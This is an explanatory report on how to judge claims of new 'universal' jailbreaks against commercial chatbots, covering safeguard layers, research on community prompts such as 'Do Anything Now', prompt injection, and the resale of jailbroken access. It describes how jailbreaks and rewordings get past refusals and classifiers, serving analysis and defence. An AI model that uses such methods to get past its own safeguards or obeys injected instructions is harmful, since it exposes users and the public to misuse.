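# Universal jailbreaks of commercial chatbots: how to judge whether a claimed discovery is new

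## What a universal jailbreak claim asserts

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as help with a cyberattack. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, though some authors use the term for a method that works on many models. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Academics, security firms and hobbyists have announced new ones ever since, and they often call them "universal".

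Such a report can have large consequences. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, and Fable 5 came back only on 1 July. In the meantime the company tested the technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws Fable 5 had found for the researchers. The jailbreak worked, but judging whether it justified nearly three weeks without the model requires some knowledge of what a jailbreak has to get past.

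### The layers of safeguards

A commercial chatbot is a large language model with other software around it. The model produces text a fragment at a time, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. The developer sets these by first training the model on a vast body of text (pretraining) and then training it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Refusal training is the innermost safeguard. Developers now include known kinds of attack in this training, with some success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

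The next layer is the instructions from the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. This may be the model's developer or a customer who has built a product on the model. The operator writes a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives along with the user's messages, and can use it to limit what the chatbot will discuss. OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command", in which the platform's rules outrank the operator's instructions and the operator's outrank the user's. Because the model processes the system prompt as more text, how reliably it follows the operator's limits depends on its training.

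A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that inspects requests or answers and blocks harmful ones, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot's willingness to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another that checks the model's answer as it streams out. A disguised request may look innocent to the first classifier, but a useful answer has to contain the forbidden material, which the second can detect. Attackers responded by getting the model to disguise its answers too, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it. Inspecting every conversation this closely takes a lot of computing, so companies first select the ones that need closer inspection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations that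 touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether to block the answer.

Anthropic has chosen classifier thresholds for Fable 5 that block many probably harmless requests, and it calls this band a safety margin. Users can legitimately complain when a request within the margin is blocked, but getting one through gains them very little, even though it is technically a jailbreak. Fable 5 also sends blocked requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the answer a user sees may not have come from Fable 5.

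The last layer works on accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains how the company summarises a user's conversations to find patterns that no single message would reveal, then issues warnings or closes accounts. Anthropic's staff also watch social media and hacker forums. OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it rates as higher risk. Anthropic also lets some customers, whom its staff vet by hand, use models without the usual output classifiers. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model on the same day and honestly report different results.

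Anthropic calls this arrangement defence in depth. No layer is perfect, but an attacker has to beat several, so jailbreaking the model is not enough to jailbreak the deployed product. OpenAI notes that the jailbreak tests in the robustness section of its system card attack the main model directly and so measure only one layer.

### Why jailbreaks exist

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak of this kind is written so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or by writing something that hardly ever follows in ordinary text. The model's training to be helpful then outweighs its training to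 be safe. Many of the role-play prompts popular on forums at the time relied on this. To test the idea, Wei and colleagues reworded two such attacks to remove the conflict. Success on OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 22% of requests to 6% for one attack, and from 25% to zero for the other.

Their second cause is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers far less than pretraining does. A model learns rare languages, codes and odd formats from its pretraining text, while the examples that teach it to refuse mostly look like ordinary requests. If someone writes a forbidden request in a form that only the pretraining covered, the model may answer it as it would any other. A weaker model can be safer against such an attack because it may not understand the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo could seldom decode requests in a certain text encoding, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of them. GPT-4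 could decode them, and gave a forbidden answer to about a third.

Wei and colleagues tried about thirty methods, a few of them from a site where users shared jailbreaks. They began with 32 requests from the companies' own red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), which the developers had already had a chance to train against. For every request, at least one method succeeded on GPT-4 and at least one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests, the figures were 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, including one that succeeded three times in four on GPT-4, but other methods still worked, so training against a known trick had stopped little beyond that trick.

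Those models and percentages are long out of date. The argument about causes has lasted better, though it was a hypothesis that could be confirmed only indirectly, since the companies keep their weights and training data secret. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as the leading hypothesis, and adds that researchers do not fully understand why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for the second cause.

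Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. The conflict of aims comes from what developers train for, whatever the model's size, and each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. The reasoning model that OpenAI now uses as a second check is a step in that direction. Still, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning. Finding a jailbreak is therefore not very surprising in itself, and anything new about it would be in the details.

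### What is not a jailbreak

Announcements often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text in the page tells the assistant to forward the user's email. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. By Willison's definitions, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted instructions with untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters.

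Not everyone follows this usage. Pillar Security, a vendor in the field, points out that two standard catalogues of attacks (one from the security foundation OWASP, the other MITRE's ATLAS) classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the operator's instructions "direct" prompt injection, which can overlap with jailbreaking. The overlap exists because both attacks exploit models' inability to reliably tell privileged instructions from a user's text, a finding by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison highlighted in 2026. To judge a claim, though, it is enough to ask who is attacking whom, whatever the announcement calls the attack.

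A universal jailbreak claim does not cover changes to a model's weights. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further until it stops refusing. This takes no clever prompt, and the copy runs without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. Wei and colleagues exclude this case by definition, because their attacker can only type into a chat and cannot see the weights or change the system prompt or earlier messages. Answers from "helpful-only" models don't count either. Developers keep these versions, which hardly refuse, to measure what their models can do, so an answer from one is not evidence about the product. A leaked system prompt is also not evidence of a jailbreak, and Anthropic does not try to prevent such leaks, since it publishes its own system prompts.

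### Five assertions in one announcement

Imagine that a small firm, Tern Security, posts this on its website, with screenshots from two chatbots: "We have discovered a universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards of every leading chatbot. It puts dangerous knowledge within anyone's reach, and no vendor has a defence." Real announcements often have a similar tone. The post contains five assertions, which a reader can check separately.

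| Assertion | Tern's wording | What a check turns up |
|---|---|---|
| It works | "defeats the safeguards" | True of one chatbot as customers use it. On the other, Tern had used a test version without classifiers. |
| It is broad | "universal", "every leading chatbot" | Tern tried twelve requests, all on one subject, and two chatbots. |
| It is new | "discovered" | A forum user posted the same method in different words eight months earlier. |
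| It matters | "dangerous knowledge within anyone's reach" | The answers contain nothing that a public library does not hold. |
| It is not yet fixed | "no vendor has a defence" | The company behind the first chatbot blocked the method two days after the post. |

On these facts, Tern has a real result, but a much smaller one than its announcement implied. With different facts, different parts of the claim would be true. If nobody had posted the method before but the classifiers caught it every time, it would be new but would not work on the product. If the forum post existed and the method got the chatbot to write an attack tool that no other software could produce, it would be old but very important. A method might also work for only one narrow task, but a serious one. And if the company reviewed a harmless trick and decided not to fix it, Tern could truthfully say that nobody had fixed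 it.

Any of the five assertions can be true while others are false, though they are not wholly independent. A method that works nowhere cannot be broad, and one that a company has fixed no longer works, so each assertion needs a date and a named product. The word "new" also needs care, because rewording an old trick is a different achievement from finding a new idea.

Real techniques can also meet some of these criteria and not others. Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5, but it was not broad. Anthropic says it also did not matter much, because every other model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic is judging its own product and had a strong reason to want the controls lifted. But it named the models it used for comparison, and government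 researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The same model had already been the subject of a more prominent claim. Shortly after its release, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced that Fable 5 was "liberated" and posted screenshots and its supposed system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson replied that getting a model past its refusals leaves the separate classifiers in force, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest was public information. Part of this dispute is over facts, such as which model wrote the answers, and the rest is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic counted only a method that beats its core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something dangerous. This definition combines whether a method works with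 whether its results matter. It is clearer to state separately whether the method got past the refusals and whether it yielded anything of consequence.

In a case from the same month, a jailbreak produced disturbing images but was not a discovery in the strict sense. Mindgard, a British AI security company, reported that ChatGPT would produce violent and sexualised images in response to a slightly altered version of a prompt template that its own researchers called widely known. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a BBC story, adds that OpenAI introduced further safeguards and that the researchers then said they had found other ways around them.

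A jailbreak can even be more important because it is not new. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has separate scores for how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A method that is already public receives the highest score on the last of these. The forum post that would invalidate Tern's claim to a discovery would therefore make the jailbreak more serious on this scale, provided that the jailbreak gave attackers something they did not already have.

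## How jailbreak prompts are found and shared online

The forum post that disproved Tern's claim to a discovery is a typical piece of prior art. Prior art is anything made public before a claimed discovery that shows the same exploit or its main idea. Anyone who announces a new jailbreak has to consider everything that users have posted on forums, chat servers and social networks since late 2022. That record is large, and nobody keeps it organized. Most of what researchers know about it comes from surveys of its first year, though a few smaller studies have followed.

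### The first year of shared prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023; final version 2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three sections of a large discussion forum, six chat servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. The paper classed 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly based on the users' own tags. Three people labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly, though that is not quite the same as agreeing with the users' tags. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, reused part of the collection, judged its labels inaccurate and relabelled the prompts by hand. The 1,405 figure is therefore closer to a count of what users called jailbreaks than of prompts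 that worked.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. Another 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific account posted 36 on three chat servers over 250 days. Its owner quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Until August 2023, the forum and the chat servers supplied 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, prompt-collection sites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to sites where users could package a prompt with a model and offer the result as a service, while people used the older forums more to advertise it.

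On average, prompts reached the websites 23 days after they first appeared on the forum or a chat server. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from a chat server to the websites and 142 days to reach the forum. This delay seems to have been deliberate, since members of the server asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Someone who searched the open web during those months could have concluded in good faith that the method was new.

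To find out how many of the 1,405 prompts were different, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity on this measure exceeded 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to group the prompts into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which the paper calls "communities".

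About 90% of these groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these smaller groups appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that effectiveness explains the difference, because users share and modify prompts that work and soon forget the rest.

The method groups prompts by spelling, so the same idea can appear in several of the 131 groups. A French translation of an English prompt would almost certainly end up in a different group from the original. "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", is among the ten most characteristic words of four of the 11 largest groups. For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) read 448 jailbreaks from similar sources and sorted them by idea into just five categories, which they divided into ten patterns. Two categories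 accounted for 359 of the prompts: those that asked the model to play a character or act out a scene, and those that asked it to imitate a different AI system. A prompt whose wording matches nothing on record can therefore still use a familiar idea.

Shen and colleagues also tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on six models, using 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which makes 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these had been online for over 240 days, so the fact that a company has not blocked a method does not show that the method is new.

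The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. It usually answered those about political lobbying, legal advice and financial advice, which were among the 13 subjects tested, even though OpenAI's policy restricted them. The questions about illegal activity are a better test, because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of them without a jailbreak. It answered 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

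A prompt's popularity was also a poor guide to how well it worked. The researchers tried 129 prompts from outside the 11 largest groups, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. A post that hardly anyone copied may therefore contain a jailbreak that works as well as a famous one.

### How "Do Anything Now" changed

"Do Anything Now" shows how one prompt can lead to a family of variants. Users told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules, which exploited the conflict Wei and colleagues described between following instructions and refusing. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January 2023, though older copies may exist outside their sources. By 9 February, variants were appearing in other parts of the forum and on chat servers. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a jailbreak that users had widely discussed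 and refined before academics or companies formally analysed it.

Piet and colleagues divide a universal jailbreak into an exploit, the text that gets past the refusal, and a payload, the forbidden request. The prompt was easy to copy because users could keep the exploit and put in their own payload. They believe most jailbreaks in circulation at the time were universal because a prompt that works for only one request is of little use to anyone else.

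Users also tested one another's prompts. Most posters were amateurs, and commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked. One website let its members vote prompts up or down and change their votes later, so a jailbreak that had stopped working could lose its place near the top of the list.

When a prompt failed, users edited it. Some edits were trivial. Yu and colleagues found many "Do Anything Now" variants that differed only in the name of the imaginary AI and worked about equally well. Other prompts became more elaborate. The average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. Prompts in the original "Do Anything Now" group averaged 426 tokens (words or parts of words), while those in a group that first appeared in February 2023 and combined several tricks averaged 934.

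Shen and colleagues measured the effect of OpenAI's fixes by running the same tests on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Average prompt, 11 largest groups | Best prompt, 11 largest groups | Average prompt, smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

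By November, a plain request was more likely to succeed than one using an average jailbreak prompt. The new version refused even simple sums if they came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, whatever the request. The safeguard was unreliable, since small changes of wording raised the success rate of the best prompts from 48% to as much as 86%, and three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged. Getting a blocked prompt to work again by rewording it is useful because it shows that the fix was narrow, but an announcement should describe the result as a repair of an old jailbreak.

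The original "Do Anything Now" group of prompts stopped spreading after October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes were the reason, but their tests can't confirm this. The prompts still worked on the June version of the model, and the next version they tested was November's. Users may also have moved on to newer prompts.

Piet and colleagues measured how fast jailbreak prompts as a whole changed. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month alone. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That increase would be a problem for a company that never updated its detector, but the great majority of jailbreaks still resembled the early ones. When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, the share it missed fell to 0.3%, which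 could not have happened if most new jailbreaks had been entirely new in kind. Part of the data is simulated, however, because the researchers sampled prompts from archived pages in proportion to users' votes, which favours prompts that stayed popular.

### Who finds them, and why

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who were trying to make language models misbehave. The activity was so new that it had no settled name. The interviewees used at least 25 terms for it, including "red teaming", "scrying" and "spellcasting", and only two called it jailbreaking. A search for early examples that uses only the word "jailbreaking" would therefore miss many of them.

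Some interviewees were research scientists or security testers at large companies. Others were students, artists and programmers, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most experimented in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were worried about the technology, and one wanted to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Some did it for work or hoped it would get them hired. Many mentioned the social credit from an interesting post, and one remembered a playful ChatGPT experiment that 100,000 people saw.

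The interviewees constantly borrowed from one another. One compared the exchange to improvised comedy, in which people keep returning to the same idea and altering it. They were careful to give credit, and one who had published a collection of examples stressed that other people had come up with most of them. But most had no system for storing their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should, and much of what the group knew survived only in screenshots on scattered websites. Professional testers also had an invitation-only channel. Even an honest finder might struggle to prove when they made a discovery or to say whose idea it began with.

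Inie and colleagues recruited the people most active in public discussion and relied on what they said about themselves. All the participants denied any wish to do harm. The study doesn't include people who kept their jailbreaks secret or sold them, so it describes only those who discuss jailbreaks openly.

Yu and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could also produce jailbreaks. They asked 46 self-rated novices and 46 self-rated experts to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants saw no example prompts beforehand and could try as often as they liked. Thirty-nine of the novices began by asking directly for the story, which never worked. Both groups often succeeded eventually, but some novices never did. Experts tended to succeed more often and get more detailed answers. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts, but this made no statistically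 significant difference.

The study covered only one, easy task. Yu and colleagues tested their collected prompts on six kinds of forbidden request, and models complied most readily with requests for misinformation. The result shows that beginners could jailbreak a chatbot in 2023, but not that they could have obtained something more dangerous or could jailbreak a current product.

The participants' strategies are more relevant to claims of novelty. Forty-one of the experts imitated known jailbreaks, often down to the names of the imaginary AIs. Novices came up with the same general strategies on their own, and their versions were more varied, perhaps because they knew fewer examples. Several people can therefore find the same jailbreak independently, and someone who has never visited a forum may sincerely believe a jailbreak is new when the forum's members have known it for months. Copied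 and reinvented jailbreaks also look much alike, unless the copier kept a name from the original.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that jailbreaking requires specialist skill. It compared conversations from dedicated jailbreak groups with those from general-purpose platforms on measures of complexity such as length and variety of vocabulary. Most differences were small or negligible.

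### How well shared prompts worked elsewhere

A jailbreak transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. In 2023 most shared prompts targeted ChatGPT, and there was little reason to expect them to work on every chatbot. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether existing prompts transferred before developing their own attacks. They took 85 prompts from a website and an earlier paper, and replaced any mention of ChatGPT with the name of the chatbot they were testing. They then asked each of four chatbots 20 questions across four forbidden areas, repeating each question ten times with every prompt. They judged the answers to all 68,000 queries by hand.

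The prompts succeeded in 21.12% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% on Google's Bard. No prompt worked consistently on Bing Chat or Bard. Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4, so the underlying model is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Deng and colleagues concluded that Microsoft and Google had added filters outside the model. It would have been wrong to call these prompts universal after testing them only on ChatGPT.

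Shen and colleagues found that a typical ChatGPT jailbreak added less than three percentage points to the success rate on PaLM 2, the model family behind Bard for much of 2023. Averaged over 13 subjects, the prompts succeeded in 55.5% of attempts, while the model answered 52.8% of the same questions with no jailbreak. They helped much more with questions about illegal activity. The single most effective prompt for PaLM 2 succeeded 91% of the time, and the best prompts for three open models reached between 94% and 97%. These higher rates seem to conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, but they don't describe the average prompt. The two studies also used different methods, since Shen and colleagues sent their queries to PaLM 2 directly, while Deng and colleagues used the public chatbot.

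Only a few prompts worked well across models. Yu and colleagues found four in their collection that succeeded more than half the time on average across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They counted any reply short of a refusal as a success, even one that contained no useful information.

All these models are obsolete, and more recent evidence suggests that community prompts have become much less reliable. Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts again transferred poorly between models.

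The 2.0% cannot be compared directly with the 2023 figures. Gasmi and colleagues tested each prompt in 71 altered forms, and some of the alterations may have spoiled a prompt that would otherwise have worked. Another 45% of the replies were neither clear refusals nor clear successes. The paper also reports 199,368 tests, although its design allows for only 126,414, and attributes the difference to repeated attempts after technical failures. The low overall rate is probably more trustworthy than the exact ranking of the models. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra are more recent, but they cover only cyberattacks and do not survey what users share.

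The 2025 study also gives some idea of where people were sharing prompts by then. Of the prompts collected, 43% came from chat servers, 31% from a discussion forum, 18% from code repositories and 8% from security forums. A search limited to prompt-collection sites would therefore miss many prompts. The researchers did not monitor those sites, so it is unclear from their figures whether the shift of late 2023 lasted.

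### Announcements and resale in 2026

Inie and colleagues noted that in the first months after ChatGPT's release, people were publishing failures of each major new model within hours. Well-known individuals now compete to be first. Pliny the Liberator quickly claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5, and in July 2026 announced another but withheld the method. A quick announcement may show who first got past a model's safeguards, but the technique can be much older than the model. The most prolific account in the 2023 survey was already reusing prompts from one model on the next. If an announcement contains only screenshots, outsiders cannot compare the method with earlier ones.

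Other people sell the jailbreaks they find. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case that the security company Cato Networks followed. On 31 March 2026 a Russian-speaking forum member posted a tutorial with six named ways of getting past Claude's refusals, and another member replied that they worked. By 21 June the person who posted the tutorial was offering a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, with the Claude jailbreaks built in. The tutorial also recommended other models for cases in which Claude still refused, so the methods were not universal. They do have a clear public date, however, so anyone who announced them as a discovery in June would not have been the first.

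Some sellers do not say whose model they use. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* on a subscription chatbot for criminals, advertised as answering any request. The service operates on the open web and publishes its prices. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's model, Grok. Its customers may believe they are paying for a different AI rather than a jailbreak.

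A business built on jailbreaks depends on methods that the model's developer can block at any time. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a service that its seller presents as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The forum advertisement, which the security company Sophos found on 24 August, offers subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website charges $22 to about $47. The seller claims the model is proprietary, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, a model family that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The cheapest version wrote a simple piece of malware when Sophos asked for one, though the researchers did not run the code. If the service does run on a downloaded copy of Qwen, Alibaba cannot withdraw it. Using that copy would also involve no jailbreak if it has no safeguards.

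Criminals also trade in stolen accounts, which are easy to confuse with jailbroken ones. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the account. These replacements help buyers get around bans, but the model's refusal training and classifiers remain in place.

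Some AI tools sold online are not what their sellers claim. According to experts cited in Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), buyers of supposed hacking AIs on the dark web are overpaying for ordinary models with their safeguards intact. A chatbot advertised as unrestricted may therefore use a new jailbreak, an old one, a model that never needed one, or no method of bypassing the safeguards.

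## Working out what "universal" means in a claim

Someone who calls a jailbreak universal may mean that it works for many requests, on many chatbots, in many subject areas, or however the request is worded. A jailbreak can do well in one of these respects and badly in the others, so nobody can test the claim until its author says which they mean.

Safety researchers usually call a jailbreak universal if it works for many different forbidden requests on a single chatbot. To test this, they apply the same method to each request on a list and count how many the chatbot answers. Working across different chatbots is called transfer, and a universal jailbreak doesn't necessarily transfer. In 2023, for example, most jailbreak prompts that worked on ChatGPT failed on Bing Chat and Bard.

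Breadth across subjects matters because companies defend some much better than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that some safeguards cover only one kind of misuse and that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology. Success on Tern's twelve requests, all on one subject, would therefore be little evidence that the jailbreak works on others. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, and an assessor should remove any such requests from the list.

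A jailbreak may also depend on how its user words the request. Piet and colleagues divide a jailbreak into an exploit and a payload, so one check is to keep the exploit fixed and see whether it works with plainly worded requests. If the finder had to rewrite each request until it got through, the rewriting may explain most of the jailbreak's success. Rewriting can also change what the user is asking for. After inviting outsiders to attack one of its systems, Anthropic ran a sample of their prompts on a model with no safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that even this model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the participants had altered the meaning of the questions.

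### How companies and testers define it

The same paper contains Anthropic's 2025 definition of a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed harmful information. The method must be reliable because beginners can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. It must work on most queries because making a weapon takes many steps, and it must produce specific instructions because general knowledge will not get a beginner through a difficult procedure.

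OpenAI reasons similarly about biological and chemical weapons in its system card for GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker would need help with one problem after another.

The 2025 definition's condition about detail excludes jailbreaks that make a chatbot answer every question, but badly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy was 74% when the questions were in plain form, 49% when they were disguised by one known attack, and 32% when they were disguised by another.

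Anthropic has defined the term in different ways. A footnote in the same January 2026 paper requires success on only "a majority of target queries", although it attributes this definition to the 2025 paper. A method that works for six requests out of ten would qualify under this wording but not under the earlier one. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a universal jailbreak as one that bypasses safeguards "very broadly" and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company used this definition to call Amazon's technique "non-universal". At the end of that month, Anthropic distinguished universal jailbreaks from minor ones, which unblock only requests that are probably harmless, and from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour.

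The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July treats universality as a matter of degree. Its breadth score rises with the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works for, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero. The number of chatbots a technique works on does not affect this score, so a method that works only on Claude can be fully universal by Anthropic's definitions.

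Outside testers mostly agree on that point. AISI applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) use it for jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards "across a wide variety of harmful queries". They treat a universal jailbreak that also works on other companies' models as a special case. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS. The security vendor Penligent emphasises that recent universal jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks in which the model used software tools.

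These definitions differ mainly in how many requests a method must work for and whether the requests may all come from one subject. None requires success on every leading chatbot, which is what Tern meant by "universal" and what many readers of an announcement would take it to mean. The definitions put no number on "wide" or "range". A claim becomes testable when its author lists the requests, products and dates and says what counted as an answer.

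### Three jailbreaks with the same average

Suppose a researcher tries three jailbreaks, X, Y and Z, on five chatbots, using the same ten requests each time. Requests 1 to 6 are about cyberattacks, and requests 7 to 10 are about biological weapons. This gives 50 combinations of chatbot and request for each jailbreak. The table lists the requests that each chatbot answered.

| Chatbot | Jailbreak X | Jailbreak Y | Jailbreak Z |
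|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–10 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| B | 1–10 | 1–6 | 3–8 |
| C | 1–10 | 1–6 | 5–10 |
| D | none | 1–6 | 1, 2, 7–10 |
| E | none | 1–6 | 1–4, 9, 10 |
| Average success | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each of the three jailbreaks succeeds in 30 of the 50 combinations, so anyone announcing one of them could truthfully report a 60% success rate. Jailbreak X completely removes the safeguards of chatbots A, B and C and has no effect on the other two. By the 2025 definition, it is universal on those three, in both subjects. Jailbreak Y works on all five chatbots for cyberattacks, so it is universal within that subject. It doesn't work for biological weapons, perhaps because all five companies have a classifier for them.

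Z's success varies with the chatbot and the request. Someone who tested it only on chatbot A, with six requests about cyberattacks, would see it succeed every time and might well announce a universal jailbreak. On chatbot C, the same person would get answers to only two of those six requests.

An assessor needs the whole table. Averages for each chatbot would not distinguish Y from Z, because every chatbot answers six requests in both cases. Averages for each request would not distinguish X from Z, because every request succeeds on three chatbots in both. Each entry also needs to be based on several attempts, since a model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time.

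Published averages leave the same ambiguity. Yu and colleagues found four prompts that succeeded more than half the time on average across three models, but a prompt could have reached that average while doing poorly on one of them. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is also an average. The remaining 8.5% could come from many methods that occasionally succeed or from a few that nearly always do, and the second would be much more worrying.

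Knowing whether one method worked on every question is more useful for judging whether a jailbreak is universal than knowing how often prompts succeeded overall. For one evaluation in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic generated about 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions on chemical weapons. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them. The paper adds that no single way of transforming the questions got answers to all ten.

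### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

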